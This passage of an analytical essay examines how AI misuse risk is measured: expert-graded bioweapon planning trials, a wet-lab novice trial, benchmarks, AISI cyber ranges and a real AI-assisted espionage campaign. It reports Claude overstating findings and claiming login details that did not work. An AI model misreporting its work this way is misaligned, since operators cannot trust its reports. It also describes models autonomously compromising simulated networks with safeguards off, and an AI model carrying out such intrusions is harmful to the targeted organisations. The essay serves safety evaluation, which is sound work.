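A lack of motive can also bias the measured uplift. Real attackers might search harder than paid participants and so do better without AI, which would reduce their uplift. They might also be afraid to discuss their plans with a company's chatbot, whereas volunteers have permission to ask it anything. Both differences would make a trial's uplift too high, though real attackers might offset them with months of practice with the model. Amazon's profiles made the plans more comparable by giving everyone in a domain the same goal and means, but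 they provide no information about these differences.

### Thresholds taken from past attacks

To decide whether a plan was reliable enough to worry about, Amazon compared the experts' estimates with the record of real plots. One database lists 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. In 214 of them (55%) somebody used the agent, and 11 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. Amazon used these percentages as the chemical thresholds and derived the other thresholds in a similar way.

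Radiological plans stand out in this comparison partly because the threshold is lowest where past attackers failed most often. Only three of 42 radiological plots led to a release, so the threshold is 7%, well below the experts' estimate of 23%. The same estimate would have fallen below the threshold in the biological domain, where it is 26%, and in the chemical domain.

There is even less data on mass-casualty attacks. No biological or radiological plot in the database caused 100 casualties, so Amazon based the thresholds on four biological cases with at least ten casualties and one radiological case with 50. The counts also depend heavily on definitions. The database includes 89 biological plots, while Bleek's narrower count of non-state efforts includes only two.

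The record also reflects factors other than skill. Some plots failed because the police intervened, and researchers can't count plots that nobody discovered. Mouton and colleagues cite 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years (about 0.02%, not the 0.0001% printed in their report) as a sign of how hard such attacks are. But an attack can also be rare because few people attempt it.

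The historical figures are more useful for checking the graders' estimates. About one in 20 recorded chemical attacks that went ahead caused at least 100 casualties. Amazon's technical experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every successful delivery would cause them. The share should be higher than in the past because the scenarios aimed at mass casualties, but a jump from one in 20 to nearly all suggests that the experts' percentages are not reliable forecasts.

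The two kinds of expert also disagreed. For biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and operational experts put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold, but the average of the two is 11.1%. One reason to use the lower figure is that an attack fails if either its science or its operation fails. However, both groups were estimating the chance for the entire plan, so at least one group's estimate must be wrong.

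Amazon's researchers acknowledge that their experts predict whether a plan would succeed without observing the outcome. They argue that this is unavoidable, because nobody can let people carry out such plans outside a controlled sandbox, and that the field needs better proxies. Both points are true, but they do not make the estimates more accurate.

Evaluators could still test parts of the method by asking participants to plan a difficult but harmless project, having experts grade the plans, and then letting people carry them out. If the grades did not predict which plans succeeded, there would be little reason to trust such grades for weapons plans. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more general approach in which evaluators measure how similar different tasks are and require a proxy task to predict performance on tasks close to it. They suggest that the proxy should account for more than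 a quarter of the variation in performance. A proxy that met this standard on harmless tasks might still fail to predict performance on an attack, but evaluators would at least know how well it predicts performance on similar tasks.

### How companies use planning trials in release decisions

Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Amazon has since used its own trial in a release decision. After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model on examples that targeted the problem and updated its content filter. It reports that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat test, but gives no figures. A lower score after such changes may mean only that the model refuses more often. More refusals still protect the public, as long as attackers can't get round them.

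Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview covers two more trials with people, one on writing virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, participants who wrote protocols with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

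Requiring both is sensible, since a model that improves a hopeless plan may not add much danger. But the argument for safety then depends on the graders' estimates of success, which are the hardest part of a planning trial to check. The number of critical failures is easier to interpret, because one expert can point to a specific mistake and another can confirm it. Reporting only that the plans failed would also hide the fall from 6.6 to 4.3, which is a warning sign.

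The companies are no longer concerned only about novices. WDBO, a US radio station, reported that Anthropic had aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, because those models were far from being able to help a sophisticated user. Anthropic is no longer certain that this is true of its current models. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

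Students with one biology course can't represent a well-resourced team, so trials like Amazon's have little bearing on that judgement. Experts now have to play the attackers as well as grade the plans. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help. In those exercises, the model failed to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. This failure is evidence of safety only if the testers were skilled enough to get the model's best answers.

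The meaning of a result also depends on how a company words its threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may provide significant uplift but says they do not meet the new threshold. A planning trial can measure help by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Measuring substitution would require comparing a team that has the model but no specialist with a team that has the specialist, which none of the three planning trials did.

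## Novices tested in a real laboratory

Graders who read an attack plan have to guess whether its author could carry it out. In a laboratory trial, novices do practical work with harmless materials and researchers measure what they produce, which replaces part of that guess with observation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with 153 people in the summer of 2025.

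### Eight weeks at the bench

None of the participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. Seventy-seven were randomly assigned to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a control group with only the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before learning which group they were in.

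For eight weeks, participants could use a fully equipped laboratory four hours a day, five days a week. Staff taught them safety but no biology. Each task had a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed a core series that models the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers kept the tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody could combine them into something dangerous.

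The scores came mostly from laboratory instruments, not from graders' opinions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions ended, but before they knew who had been in which group.

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the success rates for every task except cell culture were far below what the researchers had assumed when they chose the size of the trial.

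| Task | With AI models | Internet only | Assumed in planning (with AI / internet only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | None given |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 58% / 53% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% | 85.5% / 58.5% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 63% / 42% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | None given |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 40.4% / 18.8% |

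### Four successes against five

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI models and five without completed all three. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76), and two more successes would have put the AI group ahead.

A trial with about 75 people in each group can easily detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, the gain assumed in planning. It is much worse at detecting changes in a rare outcome. Suppose that 6% of novices succeed without AI and that the models double this to 12%. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, each group would need

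$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.06 \times 0.94 + 0.12 \times 0.88)}{(0.12 - 0.06)^2} \approx 350$$

people. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. Active Site had about a fifth of that number. Hong and colleagues used a test that looks only for improvement, which lowers the requirement to about 280 per group. By their own calculation, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

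The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's therefore runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A standard calculation from the published counts gives an interval from about 10 points in favour of the control group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. This interval excludes the 22-point gain assumed in planning, but not a rise from 6% to 12%, which would double the risk if nothing else changed.

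The result still surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them for the Forecasting Research Institute in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The trial also makes a gain of 15 points very unlikely. The 17 virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. At least in this case, expert judgement was a poor substitute for observing novices directly.

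### Progress short of the finish

On less demanding measures, the AI group did somewhat better. Its members succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier and with fewer attempts. The difference in cell culture success rates, 69% against 55%, narrowly missed statistical significance, but it became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. That comparison deserves some caution because it leaves out people who gave up, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

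Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent tests would be. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few people who start well can raise the completion rate at every step. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

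The best-known figure from the trial is an estimate that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It comes from an unplanned analysis. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. The model makes good use of sparse data, but the interval includes both no effect and a moderate reduction in success.

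Multiplying 1.42 across the three core tasks would give 2.9, but the same model's estimate for the full sequence is only 1.32. One reason is that the same people tended to succeed at more than one task. Only participants who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, so the 12% of the control group who produced the virus had completed two of the core tasks. Five people in the control group finished all three, compared with the one or two expected if success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at the other tasks. A few able novices seem to account for most of the complete successes, with or without AI.

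### Two smaller laboratory trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience had about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five of them could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. On the first attempt, three of these five succeeded, compared with one of the five in the control group. If the model had no effect, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least this large about one time in four.

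Second attempts brought the AI group's total to four. The control group's total is unclear, because the text describes one further success but then gives the total as three of five. Experts stepped in when participants in either group got stuck, so even a correct total would not show what novices can do alone. The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to show much uplift, because many people could complete it without AI.

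The staff's observations are the more useful result of the pilot. In an early version of the test, a model that could speak and look at video repeatedly told people to press a red button on machines that had none. The o1 model avoided this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers came to think that trials like theirs should record how a model helps or hinders at each step, and should not aim for statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people but would be a poor rule for the field, because a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how large the effect is.

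Anthropic's laboratory trial was smaller still, with eight participants. If four had the model and four did not, the result could be statistically significant only if everyone with the model succeeded and everyone without it failed.

### Large gains on a screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is answering questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of test questions and computer-based tasks. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI models and without them. The other 47, who had a technical background and could program, mostly completed one long task each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

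People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Active Site's participants used several of the same models in the same year, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models does not explain the much smaller effect in the laboratory.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups answered. One of the three was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about solving practical problems in the laboratory. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on it and novices with AI averaged 28%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI.

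The latest models score 55% to 61% on the same test with no human involved. In much of their data, Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often beat novices who were using models. The novices did not use the models as well as they could have, and presumably they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The study therefore mostly measures how well the models can answer the questions, minus the accuracy lost when novices pass those answers on.

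The design may also have widened the gap. Many of the participants who answered written questions were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gave them little reason to cheat by secretly using AI. It also gave them little reason to search hard when they had only the internet, which would lower the control group's scores and raise the measured uplift.

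### Why the gains did not reach the bench

An expert who writes a test question has already done part of the work by describing the problem in the right terms, including the relevant facts and asking for one answer. In the laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and decide what to tell the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants can score on an on-screen test by copying the model's answer, but in a laboratory they still have to carry out the physical work.

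A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that past weapons programmes found hard to transfer. Some evidence from the trial supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show a movement that is hard to describe in text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI models came to see the models as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that AI would have helped.

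The results for the separate tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells depends heavily on manual technique and a trained eye, yet it was the task with the clearest signs of help from AI and the core task that novices managed best without AI. Hong and colleagues call the control group's success rate much higher than anticipated, although they had assumed nearly the same rate when planning the trial. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse. The control group's 55% success rate at cell culture, achieved without a teacher, supports their argument for that skill, but the low success rates in the other core tasks do not support it more broadly.

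AI did not improve final success in DNA assembly, which required participants to choose the right materials from written genetic sequences. Choosing them is largely desk work, and the models often got it wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but its requests were no more likely to be correct. Joe Torres, who led the trial with Luca Righetti, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

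Rodriguez, Mak and Admans came to a similar view in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill was not the only obstacle. This matters for predicting the next trial because better models can correct bad advice but may do much less to make up for a lack of practical skill.

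An AI model can also help many novices with early steps without much increasing the number who finish. In an invented example, 40 of 100 novices choose the right materials unaided, and eight of those 40 have the practical ability to finish. If a model doubles the number who choose correctly to 80, but only one of the extra 40 has the practical ability, nine people finish instead of eight. Active Site's figures are consistent with this pattern, since the AI group got further on most steps and the same few people tended to succeed at several tasks, but the trial was too small to test it.

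### Novices or experts

Even a precise result for novices would not show whether novices are the people to worry about. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* guesses that the first people to cause biological harm with AI will be those who could almost have done it already and needed a little extra help, rather than complete beginners. The historical record is short but points the same way. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists, and the FBI attributed the anthrax letters to a professional.

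Experts can also get more out of a model than novices can, because they know what to ask and can discard a bad answer before spending a week on it. A model could therefore give experts dangerous help before a trial with novices showed any effect, and a company that waited for such a trial to show one would then act too late.

The argument for testing novices is that they far outnumber specialists. Suppose a country has 10 million people without laboratory training and 10,000 specialists, and the same tiny share of each group would attempt an attack. If a novice's chance of success is 0.01% and a specialist's is 5%, novices account for twice as many expected successes. If a novice's chance is 0.001%, specialists account for five times as many. Nobody knows a novice's true chance of completing an attack, and Active Site's 6.6% is not an estimate of it, because the trial provided the laboratory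 and materials, left out several stages, and used a virus that is generally considered simpler to make than influenza.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters seem to place much of the risk outside the group the trial tested. They gave a median probability of 0.3% that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. When asked to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they raised their estimate to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain for novices only about doubled the estimated risk. This may be partly because the question also covered accidental leaks, which have little to do with novices' performance.

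The trial's participants were not typical members of the public. Half came from biological fields, which makes them similar to the people with a basic technical background described in Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed how much AI helped with cell culture. But they had excluded anyone with more than a little laboratory practice, so this finding cannot show how a doctoral student would have done.

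METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published lessons from the trial in which one of the trial's senior authors calls for piloting trials with experts now. Such trials will be harder, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure. Experts also differ more from one another than beginners do. Comparing each expert's work with and without a model, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, would control for some of that variation, as long as practice on the first task did not help too much with the second.

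### Part-time weeks and last year's models

The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. Participants received hourly pay and a completion bonus, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Someone determined to cause harm might work for years. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, the trial estimates the chance of success at only one point on the time curve, near the short end.

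More time would probably raise both groups' success rates, but its effect on the gap between them is unclear. If AI mainly saves time, the control group will eventually catch up, as one of RAND's planning teams implied. If AI gets people past an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them permanently, the gap will remain or grow. The AI group's six-day lead in cell culture is compatible with either explanation.

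Participants might also have done better with more practice using the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their work. However, heavier users were not significantly more successful at cell culture, though this comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

Other restrictions could have made the measured uplift higher than it would be outside the study. Staff blocked email and messaging and barred both groups from posting on forums. Outside the study, a novice without AI could ask a knowledgeable stranger for help, and might then have less to gain from a model.

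The models used in the trial are now out of date. METR counted four new frontier models in the time it took to run the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues' summary chart shows that the models of 2026 give more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. In one case, a newer model recommended the right materials where an older one chose the wrong ones. This is a reason to expect more uplift, but it doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show what someone who asked a question in 2025 would have done with a better answer.

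A null result from 2025 provides little reassurance about later models. A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer, because if a model had clearly helped novices, a more capable successor would presumably help them too. Active Site intends to repeat the trial. By the autumn of 2026, no group appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models.

Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of an AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, another trial with 150 people would almost certainly produce another null result. However, the forecasters had already seen the 2025 outcome and may have given too much weight to a figure based on four successes.

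### The case for cheaper tests

Most developers cannot wait for a laboratory trial before each release, so they rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that a computer can grade. Epoch AI found that benchmarks made up about 40% of the biological risk evaluations in Anthropic's model cards, 50% in OpenAI's and 80% in Google DeepMind's. SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, defends the use of benchmarks. It estimates that creating one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while a trial large enough to be reliable costs millions. Testing another model costs a fraction of what it cost to create the benchmark.

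SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule out a danger. If a model performs badly even after skilled testers have tried to get its best answers, it probably lacks the knowledge to guide anyone. SecureBio concedes that benchmarks have serious faults. Test answers may leak into training data, a model may detect the test and score below its ability, and the link between scores and harm is poorly understood.

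METR replies that benchmarks can no longer rule out much, because models now beat experts on most of them. It also disputes the difference in cost. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Benchmarks often become too easy for models within months, so developers have to keep paying for new ones. METR considers the need for skilled staff a greater obstacle than money, since four people worked on the trial for over a year.

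The $1.9 million trial was too small to detect a doubling, though. A trial with 350 people in each group would have more than four times as many participants. METR notes that most of the costs are fixed, so the total would not rise in proportion, but it would probably still be well above the cost of most benchmarks.

Both organisations have an interest in the kind of test they help to produce, and their proposals are similar. METR suggests running a large trial about every six months to check the benchmarks that companies apply to each model between trials. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which is impossible once it has published a model's weights. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes standardised task libraries as one emerging solution, and these would make successive trials easier to compare.

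SecureBio proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", similar to the antibody levels that vaccine researchers use to predict protection. Researchers would identify the mistakes that stopped participants in a laboratory trial and write benchmark questions about them. If a new model answered those questions correctly, researchers would have some reason to expect novices using it to do better in the laboratory.

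Newer benchmarks are closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous results that tests built on published figures may leave out. Such tasks might have caught some of the bad advice that Active Site's participants received. But they test only the model, and not whether a novice can notice the problem, describe it and act on the answer.

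Vaccine researchers could test how well antibody levels predict protection because their trials also recorded who fell ill. To test a benchmark in the same way, evaluators would need several laboratory trials with models of different ability to see whether uplift rises with the benchmark score, but so far they have only one large trial.

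## Simulated computer networks and real break-ins

In cybersecurity, evaluators can let a whole attack run without hurting anyone. They build a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence, and tell an AI model to take it over. The model usually works alone, so the test doesn't need novices. It also doesn't need graders to guess whether a plan would work, because evaluators can see whether the model took control of the network.

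The weak point of such a test is the environment, because one simulated company stands in for many real ones. Intruders break into real companies all the time, and since 2025 some have used AI models to do much of the work. These cases provide a real-world check on results from simulated networks, though a much rougher one than the typhoid trials in Nepal and Malawi provided for the Oxford challenge trial.

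### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model completed 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each challenge tests a specific skill in isolation, whereas a real intruder must link dozens of actions across many machines.

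AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test the whole sequence, in 32 steps from exploring the network to taking it over. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections, where the model starts without login details and has to reach a protected database.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Such estimates can be far off. For its separate suite of shorter cyber tasks, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and it warns that these estimates could be too high or too low.

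In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range six times in ten. That version also became the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

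| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol (December) | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 |
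| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, a gap of three or more completions in either direction would still have occurred by chance about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is a further sign that it was better. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that range, so its failure there was little evidence either way about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

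In a long sequence, a small gain in reliability can also produce a large jump in complete attacks. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, completing three attacks in ten would require a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, and completing six in ten would require about 98.4%. The number of complete attacks can therefore stay at zero for years while models improve, then rise within months. The average number of steps completed shows the improvement earlier.

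The amount of computing also affects the result. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens could expect better results than AISI measured.

### What the range leaves out

AISI acknowledges that The Last Ones was easier than many real networks. It had no active defenders, lacked defensive tools that companies often use, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

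Defenders could greatly lower a model's success rate in an attack with so many steps. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each of the 32 steps. Only 19% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded would get through, so a model that completes the undefended range in 60% of attempts would succeed in about 12%. The real effect might be smaller, because a model with a reason to avoid alerts could choose quieter methods, but a range without defenders can't show whether it would.

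The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder first has to obtain. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* reports figures from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that in 88% of incidents at large organisations, intruders got in through deceptive messages to staff, misuse of valid accounts, or weaknesses in public-facing applications or remote-access services. Success on The Last Ones is no evidence that a model can get in by any of these routes. If a model got into one network in ten and then did as well as the newer Mythos Preview did on the range, it would take control of 6% of its targets.

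A practitioner in Paskov and colleagues' interviews wondered who would care about uplift on an unrealistic cyber task. The main features of real networks that these simulations omit would all make the task harder, so a model's failure in simulation would still be evidence that it would struggle to break into a real network alone. It would not show that a criminal using the model would struggle, since the criminal can supply whatever the model lacks.

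### A harder network

AISI spent five months building a more demanding range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

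Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route into it. This removes a threat to construct validity. A planted route guarantees that a solution exists, and a model might be good at finding such routes without being good at finding weaknesses that nobody intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the two models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

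The speed of the result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This was the opposite of the error most forecasters made about Active Site's laboratory trial, where they expected too much of AI.

The five hours in Engadget's headline was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

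The test network was also set up incorrectly, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's researchers as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". The models therefore did not break in from outside, but the result still has some value because administrators of real networks make configuration errors too. AISI plans to test an outside and an inside starting position separately in the next version.

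Help Net Security and Mathur list further differences between the test and a real attack, and they don't all point the same way.

| Feature of the test | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| No human or AI security team responded to the intrusion. | Too high for an organisation that has such a team |
| AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. | Too high for a criminal who has only the public version |
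| The models started with access to internal systems. | Too high for an attack from outside |
| One of Windows' protections was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. | Too high for a fully updated network |
| The network had no real users and no neglected old systems. | Too low where these would give an intruder an easier way in |
| The models had no internet access and no human to steer them. | Too low for a skilled attacker who uses the model as a tool |

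AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a fair description of the models' ability on this network from this starting position, since a larger budget or human guidance could only have helped them. But the result does not set a lower limit on their success against real companies. An alert security team might stop nearly all such attacks, and the test could not have detected this.

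Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, was about right on the limits of the result. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his warning that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The test may therefore overstate the danger to a bank and understate it for a small firm that hasn't updated its computers for years.

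GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate on this network above 78%, at 95% confidence. The result doesn't show how often it would succeed on other networks, and a thirteenth run on this one would add little. To estimate how many companies a model could break into, AISI would need to test it once on each of many different networks. It has published results for only three ranges, and each takes months to build.

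#### Testing a copy of a real system

Testers can also make tests more realistic by using a real environment, with its owner's permission. AISI has run several models against its own staging environment, a version of its computer systems used for trying out changes. The staging environment has exactly the same detection systems and defences as the live version. All the models found weaknesses worth fixing.

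These weaknesses occurred naturally and the defences were real, so the result is better evidence about real systems than another test with planted weaknesses would be. But it comes from one organisation's network, and an organisation that employs specialists in AI-assisted hacking is not typical. Finding a weakness is also only part of an attack. Companies regularly pay security firms to attack their systems in this way, so evaluators could compare AI models across many such engagements to learn how much success varies between networks.

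#### Cheap attempts

The cost of a run may matter as much as the success rate. At $168 each, 100 runs would cost $16,800. If each run targeted a different company and had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87%. A criminal who wants money from anyone can accept a very low success rate, but a spy who wants a particular company's secrets needs a high one against that company.

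NCSC head Richard Horne expects this kind of growth. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports his warning in November 2026 that cyber incidents may rise to an unprecedented level, because attackers can now find and exploit old, tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale. He did not think AI had invented new ways to attack. A month later AISI reported that the Astra models had devised techniques of their own, but Horne's point still holds, because criminals don't need original research to break into a neglected network. In the product of attempts, success and harm, he was describing a rise in attempts, which no range measures.

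### Intruders who used AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign in which intruders used its Claude models against about 30 organisations. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of important decisions in each operation. The intruders succeeded in a small number of cases.

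Anthropic detected this campaign in September 2025, about seven months before any model completed The Last Ones. Every model would have failed a safety test based on that range in autumn 2025, when a group of intruders was already getting into real organisations with a model's help. The score of a model working alone can therefore be a poor guide to what a skilled group can do with it, and here the score was too low.

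Human operators probably made up for the models' weaknesses. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. On a simulated network, such an error can end an attempt or waste much of its budget, but an experienced operator can notice the error and redirect the model. The group also chose its own targets and needed only some of its attacks to succeed.

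The campaign does not show how much the model added, because there was no control group and a capable state group might have broken into the same organisations without AI, perhaps more slowly or with more staff. The evidence also comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which could see how the intruders used its models but not everything that happened inside the targets. The result of "a small number" out of about 30 also can't be used as a success rate for criminals in general, because most lack the skills, money and protection of a state-sponsored group.

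The Jakarta Post mentions more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget identifies the British target as the Department for Work and Pensions, some of whose online services were down for days. These incidents are evidence that attackers are using AI against large organisations with real defences. But "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a model that carried out most of the intrusion to one that helped write a convincing email, so the cases can't confirm or refute a particular score on a cyber range.

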